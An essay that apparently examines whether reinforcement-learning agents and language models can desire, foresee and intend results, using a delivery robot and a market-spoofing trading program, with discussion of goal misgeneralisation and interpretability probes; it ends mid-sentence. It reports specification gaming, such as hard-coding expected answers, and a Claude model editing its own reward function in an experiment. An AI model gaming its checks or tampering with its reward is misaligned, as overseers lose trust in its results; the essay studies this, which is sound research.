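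One objection to Schroeder's theory is that it would allow a creature unable to move or feel to desire sunny days, provided that it could represent them and learn in the right way. Another concerns the word "reward". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* explains that Schroeder equates reward in learning theory with reward in the ordinary sense of getting something one desires. This lets him move from a theory of learning to a theory of desire. The move is less convincing for software, where "reward" is just the engineers' name for a number. If they had called it a "correction signal", few people would infer that the program desires whatever triggers it.

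Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but identifies them with expected reward. In his example, Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. As an adult, he buys one and his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, Homer did not desire the bar, which seems wrong. Schroeder could reply that Homer desired a certain taste and was mistaken about which bar would provide it. Pober's stronger argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want, but received reward arrives only afterwards.

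Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions can be true or false, whereas desires cannot. Pober replies that they wrongly assume desires cannot represent anything. The objection also seems weak for a learning program. In Q-learning, the program uses the same stored number to predict reward, which it can get wrong, and to choose an action.

The two theories differ on outdated values. Suppose the designer stops rewarding deliveries, but the robot's estimates are still 9 and 10. Until experience corrects them, the robot will keep heading for the office. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that it no longer desires to deliver, while Pober's implies that it still does. Pober's answer fits criminal law better, because intent in criminal law depends on the agent's own beliefs, including false ones.

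Pober's theory does not make the door an object of desire, even though the door has a high value. A desire for juice is the state that makes the reward system respond to signs of juice, such as the blinking light, but its object is the juice. The door is likewise a sign of delivery. But Pober requires a real link in the mind between the sign and what it signifies, and a robot that learned by Q-learning stores no such link. An investigator would have to supply it from the training environment, and Ashton and Franklin think doing so is legitimate.

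Reinforcement learners have a better claim to be agents than most software does. Patrick Butlin, in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, compares them with supervised learners, which learn from examples of correct outputs. Both learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learners are sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what it makes possible later. The delivery robot goes to the door because of what it can do from there, even though reaching the door earns no reward. This is a reason to treat the robot as having goals, but it is not enough to identify which of the things it brings about are its goals.

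### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this *reward hypothesis* among the field's dogmas. If it is false, some goals have no reward function for an investigator to find.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries between histories. Under their assumptions, a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

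- *Completeness:* it ranks any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
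- *Temporal γ-indifference:* adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by that step's discount factor.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a number u that measures the worth of each whole history. The fifth allows this worth to be split into steps. If a history begins with step t and continues with h, its worth is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as a value function. The discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step.

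Goals with hard limits can violate these conditions. The bank gave its trading program such a goal, which was to make as much profit as possible within fixed limits on risk. Suppose the bank allows at most a 5% chance of breaching a loss limit. Strategy A earns 10 with a 10% chance of a breach, and strategy B earns 2 with no chance of a breach. The bank prefers B because A is not allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the program uses its strategy or stays out of the market. A then has an expected profit of 5 and a 5% chance of a breach, which is allowed, while B has an expected profit of 1. The bank now prefers A, which violates independence.

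A designer might try to express the limit as a penalty of λ for each breach. Without the coin toss, the program prefers B if 10 − 0.1λ is less than 2, so λ must be above 80. With the coin toss, it prefers B if 5 − 0.05λ is less than 1, which gives the same threshold. No penalty can therefore make it strictly prefer B in the first case and A in the second, as the bank does. The reward expresses a slightly different goal from the bank's even before training begins.

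Many goals meet the five conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that their result applies both to an agent's own goals and to those of a designer who rewards it. But the result concerns only whether a reward can express a goal, so it does not show that training on the reward gives an agent that goal.

### Reward as a cause of goals

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent but usually does not become its goal. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so you come to value pizza and company more than the reward signal itself. Similarly, if someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's ways of finding and moving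 rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, Turner does not expect it to seize the button, because training never reinforced decisions made to get reward.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The delivery robot never faced this choice in training, because delivery and reward always came together. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the office is the only red room, the robot's training also selects for reaching red rooms. The door's value of 10 is therefore consistent with the robot aiming to deliver parcels, reach red rooms or collect reward. This ambiguity may not matter much for the spoofing program, because it has to cancel its bait orders whether it aims at real profit or at the number that records profit.

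How far the argument applies depends on the algorithm. Turner now limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods and accepts that value iteration, run to completion, would make an agent pursue the reward. A huge reward on the far side of the world would raise the value of every state on the way there, until the best policy was to go and get it. He considers this irrelevant to realistic agents, because they cannot try everything, but it is relevant to a robot with three states, which can learn its values exactly and use them to choose actions. A policy-gradient agent may also have a value function, but usually as a separate part that helps to train the policy and does not choose actions. Its values then estimate future reward and are only indirect evidence of what the policy is aiming at.

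Critics think that Turner understates the role of reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports a reply from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* takes a middle position by distinguishing *target states*, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from a *success metric*, which measures how valuable those states are. Reward is the metric, and the agent acquires its targets by optimising for it. An agent that keeps learning also needs the metric to decide when to pursue its present targets and when to look for better ones. This distinction suits direct intent well because the result X = x is a target state, and the reward helps to explain how it became one.

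In a later reassessment, TurnTrout separates reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem is gaming the specification, but this does not show that it values the score for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials by his count. But he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, and has withdrawn one of his arguments against it, which assumed that an agent would form its main goals before it had any concept of reward. A language model learns that concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

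If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" while working on a task, that does not show that it values reward for its own sake. Turner points out that it might, but it might instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

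## Where the inference from value to desire fails

A language model that writes about reward may not value reward, and an agent may not want something just because its value function assigns it a high number. For example, the delivery robot's door has a value of 10 only because the office is behind it.

### Means that pass for ends

An investigator can find out what the door's value depends on by letting a copy of the robot keep learning after deliveries stop earning reward. If each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target, the estimate for the step into the office falls from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the estimate for going to the door also falls towards zero. If the designer also rewarded arrival at the door, the estimate for going there would stay above zero.

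Criminal law makes the confusion less damaging, because whoever intends an end also intends the means it requires. If the robot cannot reach the office without passing the door, it intends both, and a court need not know which it wants for its own sake. But an agent can keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode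 trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Anyone who inferred from the reward function that the agent valued keys only as a means would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

Language models can show a similar pull. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

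### Shaping changes values but not disappointment

Engineers often speed up learning with extra rewards for progress, a practice known as *shaping*. Careless shaping backfires: a robot that earns a bonus whenever it reaches the door may walk back and forth to collect it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this, which Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for a step from s to s′:

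F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the door has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step to the door gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The step from the door into the office gets an extra 0 − 5 = −5, which reduces its reward from 10 to 5. Discounted to the start, the two extras cancel, because 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. On any route, leaving a state cancels the extra reward for entering it. The total discounted reward of every route from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

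The values do change. The door is now worth 5, and the start is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

| | Start | Door | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value without shaping | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Value with a potential of 5 at the door | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The start now ranks above the door, although the robot behaves as before. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential, whatever the policy. The designer may choose any potentials for states that don't end the episode, so those states can end up in any order. Comparing arrivals solved the bookkeeping problem but does not help here, because arriving at the door is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 and arriving at the office is worth only 5.

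Prediction errors are more robust. Write δ for the error without shaping and δ* for the error with it. The shaped reward is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and each value is lower by its potential, so

δ* = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

The potentials cancel, leaving r + γV(s′) − V(s), or δ. For the robot whose last step succeeds with probability 0.8, the door was worth 8 without shaping, so success produced an error of +2 and failure an error of −8. With shaping, the door is worth 3. Success earns 5, for an error of 5 − 3 = +2, and dropping the parcel earns 0 − 5 = −5, for an error of −5 − 3 = −8. Both errors are unchanged, and so is the gap of 10 between them. An investigator can therefore use the gap without knowing whether the designer used this kind of shaping.

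This holds for a robot that has finished learning. During training, the errors match only if the two robots' initial estimates differ by the right amount. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates throughout as one without it if both have the same experiences and the unshaped learner's initial estimates in each state are higher by that state's potential. If both robots start from zero, the first trip to the door gives the shaped robot an error of 4.5 and the other an error of 0.

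### What behaviour can reveal about reward

Calculating the gap still requires access to the agent's rewards and values. An investigator without that access might try to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Economists do the same when they infer people's preferences from their choices over time. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) lists this among the basic difficulties of both fields.

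Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of an agent's reward remains hidden even with unlimited data on its behaviour. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. An agent that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how serious it is. Two kinds of change to the reward would still leave this agent's behaviour the same. One is potential-based shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, and even an observer who knew all the agent's action values could not detect it.

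That second change matters for intent. Suppose one robot earns 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing for dropping it. With a success rate of 0.8, its last step is worth 8. A second robot earns 8 for attempting the last step, whatever happens to the parcel, so its last step is also worth 8 and the two robots behave identically. But the first robot earns 10 more for success than for failure, while the second earns the same either way and so has a reason only to try. To calculate this difference, an investigator needs the reward for each outcome as well as the stored values.

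Changing the environment can distinguish the two robots. If a worn gripper cuts the success rate to 0.4 and both robots relearn their values, the last step is worth 4 to the first robot and still 8 to the second. But Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward fitting an agent's action values perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in another where the same actions have different consequences.

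*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), however, shows that if two agents have the same reward but suitably different discount factors or environments, their behaviour together determines the reward up to an added constant. The delivery robot shows why a second discount factor helps. At the door, it can deliver the parcel or mistakenly turn back. With γ = 0.9, delivering beats turning back by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 without shaping and by 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 with it, so nobody can tell the two rewards apart from the robot's behaviour. If the designer retrains the robots on the same rewards with γ = 0.5, the advantage of delivering becomes 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for the unshaped robot and 5 − (−1.5) = 6.5 for the shaped one, so the two will turn back by mistake at different rates.

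These results are of limited help in establishing intent. The bank that trained the trading program already has its reward function, so recovering it from behaviour would only confirm what the program was trained on. The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal or errs in a particular way. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard assumptions about how agents choose are well known to be wrong in most applications.

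### One value for several results

Even with the right reward and accurate values, an investigator faces a mismatch. A value belongs to a whole state of the world, whereas direct intent concerns one result within it. Suppose a bell in the office rings at every delivery and never at any other time. The robot then knows only two outcomes:

| | Bell rings | Bell stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | worth 10 | never happened |
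| Parcel not delivered | never happened | worth 0 |

The gap of 10 between the two known outcomes could reflect a desire for delivery, for the sound of the bell, or for both. When the robot drops the parcel, the bell doesn't ring either, so the robot's disappointment doesn't show which of these it desired. The investigator needs the values of a silent delivery and of a bell without a delivery, but the robot has experienced neither.

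If the robot stores its values in a table, training never updated those two entries, so they still hold the designer's starting value. With a starting value of 0, the robot would seem indifferent to silent deliveries, and with a starting value of 20 it would seem to prefer them. A neural network produces an informed estimate for states that were not in its training, because it generalises from similar ones. But that estimate depends on the network's design as well as its training.

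Counterfactual definitions of intent avoid the bundle by considering one result at a time. Ward and colleagues' definition, for example, supposes that a single outcome is guaranteed and lets everything else follow from it. Applying such a definition requires knowing how the agent would respond to combinations of conditions it may never have met, and its past behaviour may not show this. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each works in patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

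Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that make identical predictions about everything the AI saw in training. Once the drug fixes blood pressure, their predictions differ. One predicts that the first treatment succeeds for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while the other predicts 80% for the first and 40% for the second. The AI could be using either model, so we cannot tell from its record which treatment it would now choose. But they also prove exactly when the record is enough to rule out a choice, which tends to be easier if the fixed condition was common in training.

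The same problem affects the spoofing program. In its training, cancelling a bait order usually coincided with a fall in price, so the gap of 8 in favour of cancellation may partly reflect the fall. An investigator could simulate a market in which the program cancels but the price doesn't change. But if its training included no such market, the program's values there are extrapolations. A designer who foresees the question can do better by breaking the correlation during training, for example by letting the robot's bell fail at random.

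### When the value estimate and the policy disagree

Langosco and colleagues tested what an agent does when features that always occurred together in training are separated. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, they placed it at random. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what earned reward in training.

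Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels. A maze task with cheese as the reward needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the corner region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

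Features other than location can also take the place of the goal. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. At test time, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

The CoinRun agent also had a value function, so Langosco and colleagues could compare its values with its behaviour. It was an *actor-critic* agent, in which the critic estimates values only to help train the policy, called the actor. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

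The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin that earned the reward had always been in training. If the actor had been pursuing the states the critic rated highest, it should have stopped there or come back. But it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

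This is a problem for the disappointment test. No step beyond the wall earns a reward, so the prediction error there is γV(s′) − V(s), which is negative as the estimate falls. By that measure, the agent is disappointed by something it does every time. The reverse case would be more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values, in which case inspecting the critic would be falsely reassuring.

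The best reply is to distinguish wrong values from idle ones, which play no part in choosing actions. A Q-learning robot acts on its stored values, so even wrong ones can be good evidence of what it wants. The critic's values are idle once training is over. They helped shape the policy, but they are not the agent's reason for going right.

### Looking for values inside language models

Researchers can test whether a value is idle by altering it inside the system and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried something close to this. They trained a small network, called a probe, on a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when it used less than 1% of the model's neurons, and they named these *value neurons*. They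 also found neurons whose activity tracks prediction errors, which they called *dopamine neurons*. In their examples, one of these peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

They then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a model based on Qwen-2.5-7B. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. When they switched off the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%. They also tested the model's recall of facts with the value neurons in one of these layers switched off, and it hardly changed.

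The value neurons therefore appear to contribute to the model's performance, although Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that their method may have partly picked out neurons with unusually large activity. It is less clear that these neurons have anything to do with desire. Xu and colleagues chose to define "value" as the chance of a correct answer. A weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it, and a model could likewise track its chance of being right without aiming to be right. Switching off neurons that the model uses to reason would also lower its score, whatever those neurons represent.

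Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal itself in the activity of GPT-OSS-20B. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its target. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map. This suggests that many of the wrong moves came from a mistaken picture of the maze and not from a lack of interest in the target, which is useful for judging intent.

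But the map shows only that the model had information about its target, which the prompt had supplied. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the target or the model was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. Replacing it in a single layer at the positions their probes had read had no effect. A probe can therefore find information about a goal in a place where changing that information does not change what the model does.

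### Systems without a value function

Some agents never have a value function, and an actor-critic agent can run without its critic after training. Ashton and Franklin describe a trained agent as simply looking up the action for the current state.

An investigator can still estimate values by running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the rewards. Xu and colleagues did this to measure how each step of an answer changed the chance of success. But the investigator has to decide what to reward. In the CoinRun training levels, the agent's policy scores well whether the reward is for coins or for reaching the right-hand end. In the test levels, it scores well only when the reward is for reaching the right-hand end. That rules out coins as the agent's goal, but it doesn't establish that the right-hand end is the goal, because an agent can reliably bring about something it doesn't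 aim at. For example, a garden robot that always takes the shortcut through the flowers would score perfectly on a reward for crushing them, even if that isn't its aim.

The other approach is to work backwards from the policy to the values. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) shows that, for policies learned from an expert's demonstrations, this recovers how the expert ranks the actions available in a state, but not how good the state is. Suppose that, in a certain state of the market, the trading program cancels an order 95% of the time and leaves it open 5%. Under the usual assumption that the odds grow exponentially with the difference in value, cancelling is worth ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 more than leaving the order open, on a scale that depends on how consistently the program picks the better action. The two values could be 2.9 and 0, or 102.9 and 100.

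An investigator can therefore infer an agent's preference between results from its policy only if the agent can choose between them. The trading program can choose whether to cancel, so an investigator can find out whether it prefers to do so when a buyer approaches. The program cannot set the price directly, so its policy is less direct evidence of whether it wants the price to fall.

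## Whether the agent must foresee what it causes

A trading program may want the price to fall without directly intending the fall. The condition of foreseeable causality also requires the program to estimate, when it places its orders, that they can push the price down. An investigator can check this in a program that predicts the consequences of its actions, but it is less clear what to check in one that learned by trial and error and stores no predictions.

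### Causing a result and expecting to cause it

An agent can cause a result without expecting to, and can expect to cause one without doing so. In each of these cases, the agent wants the other person dead:

| | The act causes the death | The act does not cause a death |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks it might | An assassin fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, and hits | An assassin shoots a man who died in his sleep an hour earlier |
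| The agent has no such thought | Louis loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle he was driving to murder | A nephew posts his uncle a birthday card, and the uncle enjoys it |

Of the four, only the assassins intend to kill by the act described. Intent concerns an agent's reasons for acting, and a causal link the agent doesn't know about can't be one of them. The agent must also believe in the link when it acts. A cook who unknowingly serves poisonous mushrooms, and is pleased to hear the next day that a hated guest has died, did not intend the death.

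A causal model makes the condition more exact. The agent must consider possible at least one setting in which, according to its subjective model, its action would be an actual cause of the result. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intent implies a similar condition.

The distant assassin meets this condition even if he thinks he has only a 1% chance of killing his target. A wedding guest who fires into the air may also think there is a 1% chance of killing someone, but he is merely reckless, not a would-be murderer, because only the assassin is trying to kill.

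Such a low threshold causes trouble with programs, because many learned models give every outcome a nonzero probability. A garden robot with such a model would assign a tiny probability to cutting a buried cable and blacking out the street, so it would "foresee" what should count as a freak accident. One remedy is to ignore any possibility too small to affect the agent's choices. The assassin's 1% chance would still count, because without it he would have no reason to fire.

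In England, a man who shoots a corpse is guilty of attempted murder if he thought his victim was asleep. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can attempt an offence that the facts make impossible, and the court judges his intent on the facts as he believed them to be. He must also have done something "more than merely preparatory". Firing does not affect whether the victim is alive in the objective model, but it does in the man's own model.

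Learned models are often wrong, so a program will often intend a result it cannot cause. Suppose a trading program was trained in a simulated market where large sell orders lowered the price, and now trades in a real market too big for its orders to matter. If it has learned to predict the fall and places its orders for that reason, it intends the fall, although it cannot cause one. Treating every such case as intent would condemn policies that could never hurt anyone. But a regulator has good reason to care about this program, since it would do harm in a smaller market.

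Louis is harder to classify than the table suggests. Ward and colleagues explain his case with two models. In the objective model, the uncle and the pedestrian are the same person. In Louis's subjective model, they are separate variables, so hitting the pedestrian has no effect on the uncle. Louis therefore did not intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian.

The four conditions of direct intent give the same answer if we apply them to the moment when Louis lost control, but a different one if we apply them to the whole drive. Louis chose to set out, believed that the journey could lead to his uncle's death, and wanted it to. So he set out with the intent to kill, and his uncle died as a result. But he did not kill his uncle intentionally, because the death came about through an accident and not through his plan. The four conditions cannot draw this distinction because, by design,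 they leave out whether and how the agent succeeds. To connect a program's intent with an actual harm, an investigator has to compare how the program expected to cause the harm with how the harm came about. If a spoofing program's sell orders happen to crash the exchange's display, and the price falls because traders panic, the program intended a fall in price but did not intentionally cause this one.

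### Training history in place of belief

Louis had a model of the world, although it was wrong. A garden robot trained by Q-learning has none, only stored values such as 9 for cutting across the flower bed and 8.1 for taking the path. Ashton and Franklin argue that such an agent can nevertheless act with intent. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. People act intentionally out of habit, without working out the consequences each time.
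2. Training made the agent's action more probable because the action led to the result, and this history can do the work of a belief.
3. If explaining the action requires a model of the world, the environment in which the agent trained can supply it.

For the first premise, Ashton and Franklin draw on Herbert Simon, who described intuition as recognition, in which a familiar situation cues a stored response. A trained policy works the same way. They also cite Donald Davidson's remark that we cannot suppose people deliberate whenever they act intentionally. The law seems consistent with this, since a provoked killer acts on impulse, yet provocation can only reduce the killer's guilt, not remove it. They acknowledge that automatism, the defence available to someone who commits a crime while asleep, is a possible counterexample. If model-free agents resemble sleepwalkers, they may be incapable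 of intent.

The premise is plausible for people, but it supports the case for robots less than it appears to. Ashton and Franklin take much of it from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the person has a conscious intention when starting it or formed a relevant one earlier. A commuter who drives home without thinking can still call to mind her goal and route, and her habit rests on them even if we leave consciousness aside. The robot's habit never rested on anything of the kind. Habits therefore show that intent does not require a new prediction before every action, but they don't show that an agent can have intent without ever making predictions.

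The second premise is mistaken because a person can keep a habit without still believing what led to it. Suppose a girl learns to take the long way to school because a fierce dog lives on the short one. Thirty years later, she has forgotten the dog but still takes the long way through the village. The dog explains her habit, but she no longer believes that the long way avoids a dog, and we would not say that she intends to avoid one. In criminal law, the relevant belief is the one she holds when she acts.

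Copying raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer types the values 9 and 8.1 into a second robot that has never left its box. The two robots are now identical and will behave the same way, but if only training history counts as belief, only the first has any belief about the flower bed.

A defender could reasonably reply that the stored 9 is itself a present belief, but it is a belief about how much reward will follow, not about what will happen. The number would be the same if the reward came from delivering tools, scaring pigeons or crushing flowers, so the robot at most foresees reward. Ashton and Franklin admit that their agent does not know whether the result is even possible from where it stands. Their test for disappointment does not help here, because disappointment is evidence of what an agent wants, and an agent can want a result without foreseeing that its action could cause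 it.

The third premise is more promising. Simon observed that someone who has learned by hand to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on pegs, may be unable to explain the solution without the puzzle in front of her. Ashton and Franklin think a learned policy is similarly hard to explain apart from the environment that shaped it. They conclude that model-free agents can perhaps be called intentional only when considered together with that environment.

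This approach handles mistaken beliefs well. If large sell orders moved prices in the simulator but do not move them in the real market, the simulator supplies the false belief on which the program's policy depends. But the approach can also attribute far too much foresight to an agent. A detailed garden simulator might track worms, soil moisture and wheel noise. If the robot foresaw everything the simulator could compute, it would foresee more than any gardener. The knowledge condition excludes the worms if the robot cannot detect them, but it does not exclude the noise, which the robot can hear.

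A narrower rule would treat the agent as foreseeing only results that affected its rewards in training. For the spoofing program, these include the fall in price, the cheap purchase and the cancellation that prevented an unwanted sale. The rule would exclude freak accidents, which is the main purpose of the foresight condition. It could work as a legal rule, since a program is not a legal person and the law is free to treat the training environment as part of the program. But it would be a substitute for foresight, because the program itself would still have no beliefs about prices.

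### The outcome devaluation test

Psychologists face the same question with rats, which also cannot report what they expect. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge that the action produces an outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. If the outcome loses its value, a goal-directed action should stop, but a habit should continue.

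Christopher Adams and Dickinson published a classic test of this in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. Then, with no lever present, they made some rats ill after they ate the first kind and others ill after they ate the second, until each group refused the food that had preceded its illness. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets. The rats that had learned to refuse the food earned by pressing now pressed less than the others.

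Withholding the pellets in the final stage is essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without the pellets, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing anyway, which suggests that a goal-directed action can turn into a habit.

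A purely model-free learner fails this test. Suppose eating a pellet is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, so pressing the lever is worth 9. Illness then lowers the value of eating to −10. A learner with a model can work out that pressing leads to a pellet it would now leave alone, which is worth 0, so it has no reason to press. A Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took. Its estimate for eating falls, but its estimate for pressing stays at 9 because it has not pressed the lever since. Pressing without getting food will gradually lower that estimate, but no faster than if the food were still good. The Q-learner can take account of the illness only by retraining, which means pressing, receiving a pellet and finding that the pellet is now worthless.

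An investigator could run the same test on the spoofing program by simulating a market in which cheap purchases are no longer profitable. If the program has a frozen, purely model-free policy and cannot detect the change, it will keep placing bait orders, which makes its spoofing a habit by Dickinson and Balleine's criterion.

A program that fails this criterion may still deserve the charge. People reach for the light switch when they enter a room even during a power cut. Their action has become insensitive to its outcome, but when they pressed the switch the night before, they meant to turn on the light. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to excuse a shoplifter who reaches for the shelf out of habit. The criterion therefore seems too strict as a definition of criminal intent. It is still a good test of whether the agent itself connects its action with the outcome. If a program fails it,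 any argument that the program foresaw the outcome has to rely on its training.

Some agents receive their goal as an input, so they can adapt to a new goal without retraining. If a robot of this kind is told to fetch the rake instead of the spade, it changes its route at once. An agent that does this well for many goals seems to need some knowledge of where its actions lead, even if nobody gave it a model.

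### Predictions that nobody designed

Engineers also call any agent trained without an explicit model "model-free", but a large neural network may still learn to make predictions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

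Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves. They could also watch the agent's plans change. In one level, the agent first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. By altering a plan inside the network, they could steer the agent into carrying out a different one.

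This is much better evidence of foresight than training history. The agent represents where the boxes will go before it acts, and it uses that representation to act. Its plans often contained errors, but people's plans do too. The finding concerns one type of network in a game with no randomness where the agent can see everything, so it shows only that an agent labelled model-free can have foresight.

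In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied when an agent must have learned a model of its environment. They considered agents that keep making good decisions after many different changes to their environment, as long as they are told what has changed. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment faces this kind of task. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. The model is exact if the agent always decides optimally, and approximate if it makes small errors.

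Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the part of the world that determines how well the agent performs. This fits a program that diagnoses diseases, but not a robot that moves parcels or a trader who moves prices. In the law of intent, foresight concerns the effects of one's own actions, which this assumption leaves out. They expect that the result can be extended to these effects.

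### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with actions that do change the world. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent receives a goal as an input, which may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They proved that the agent's choices then reveal the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

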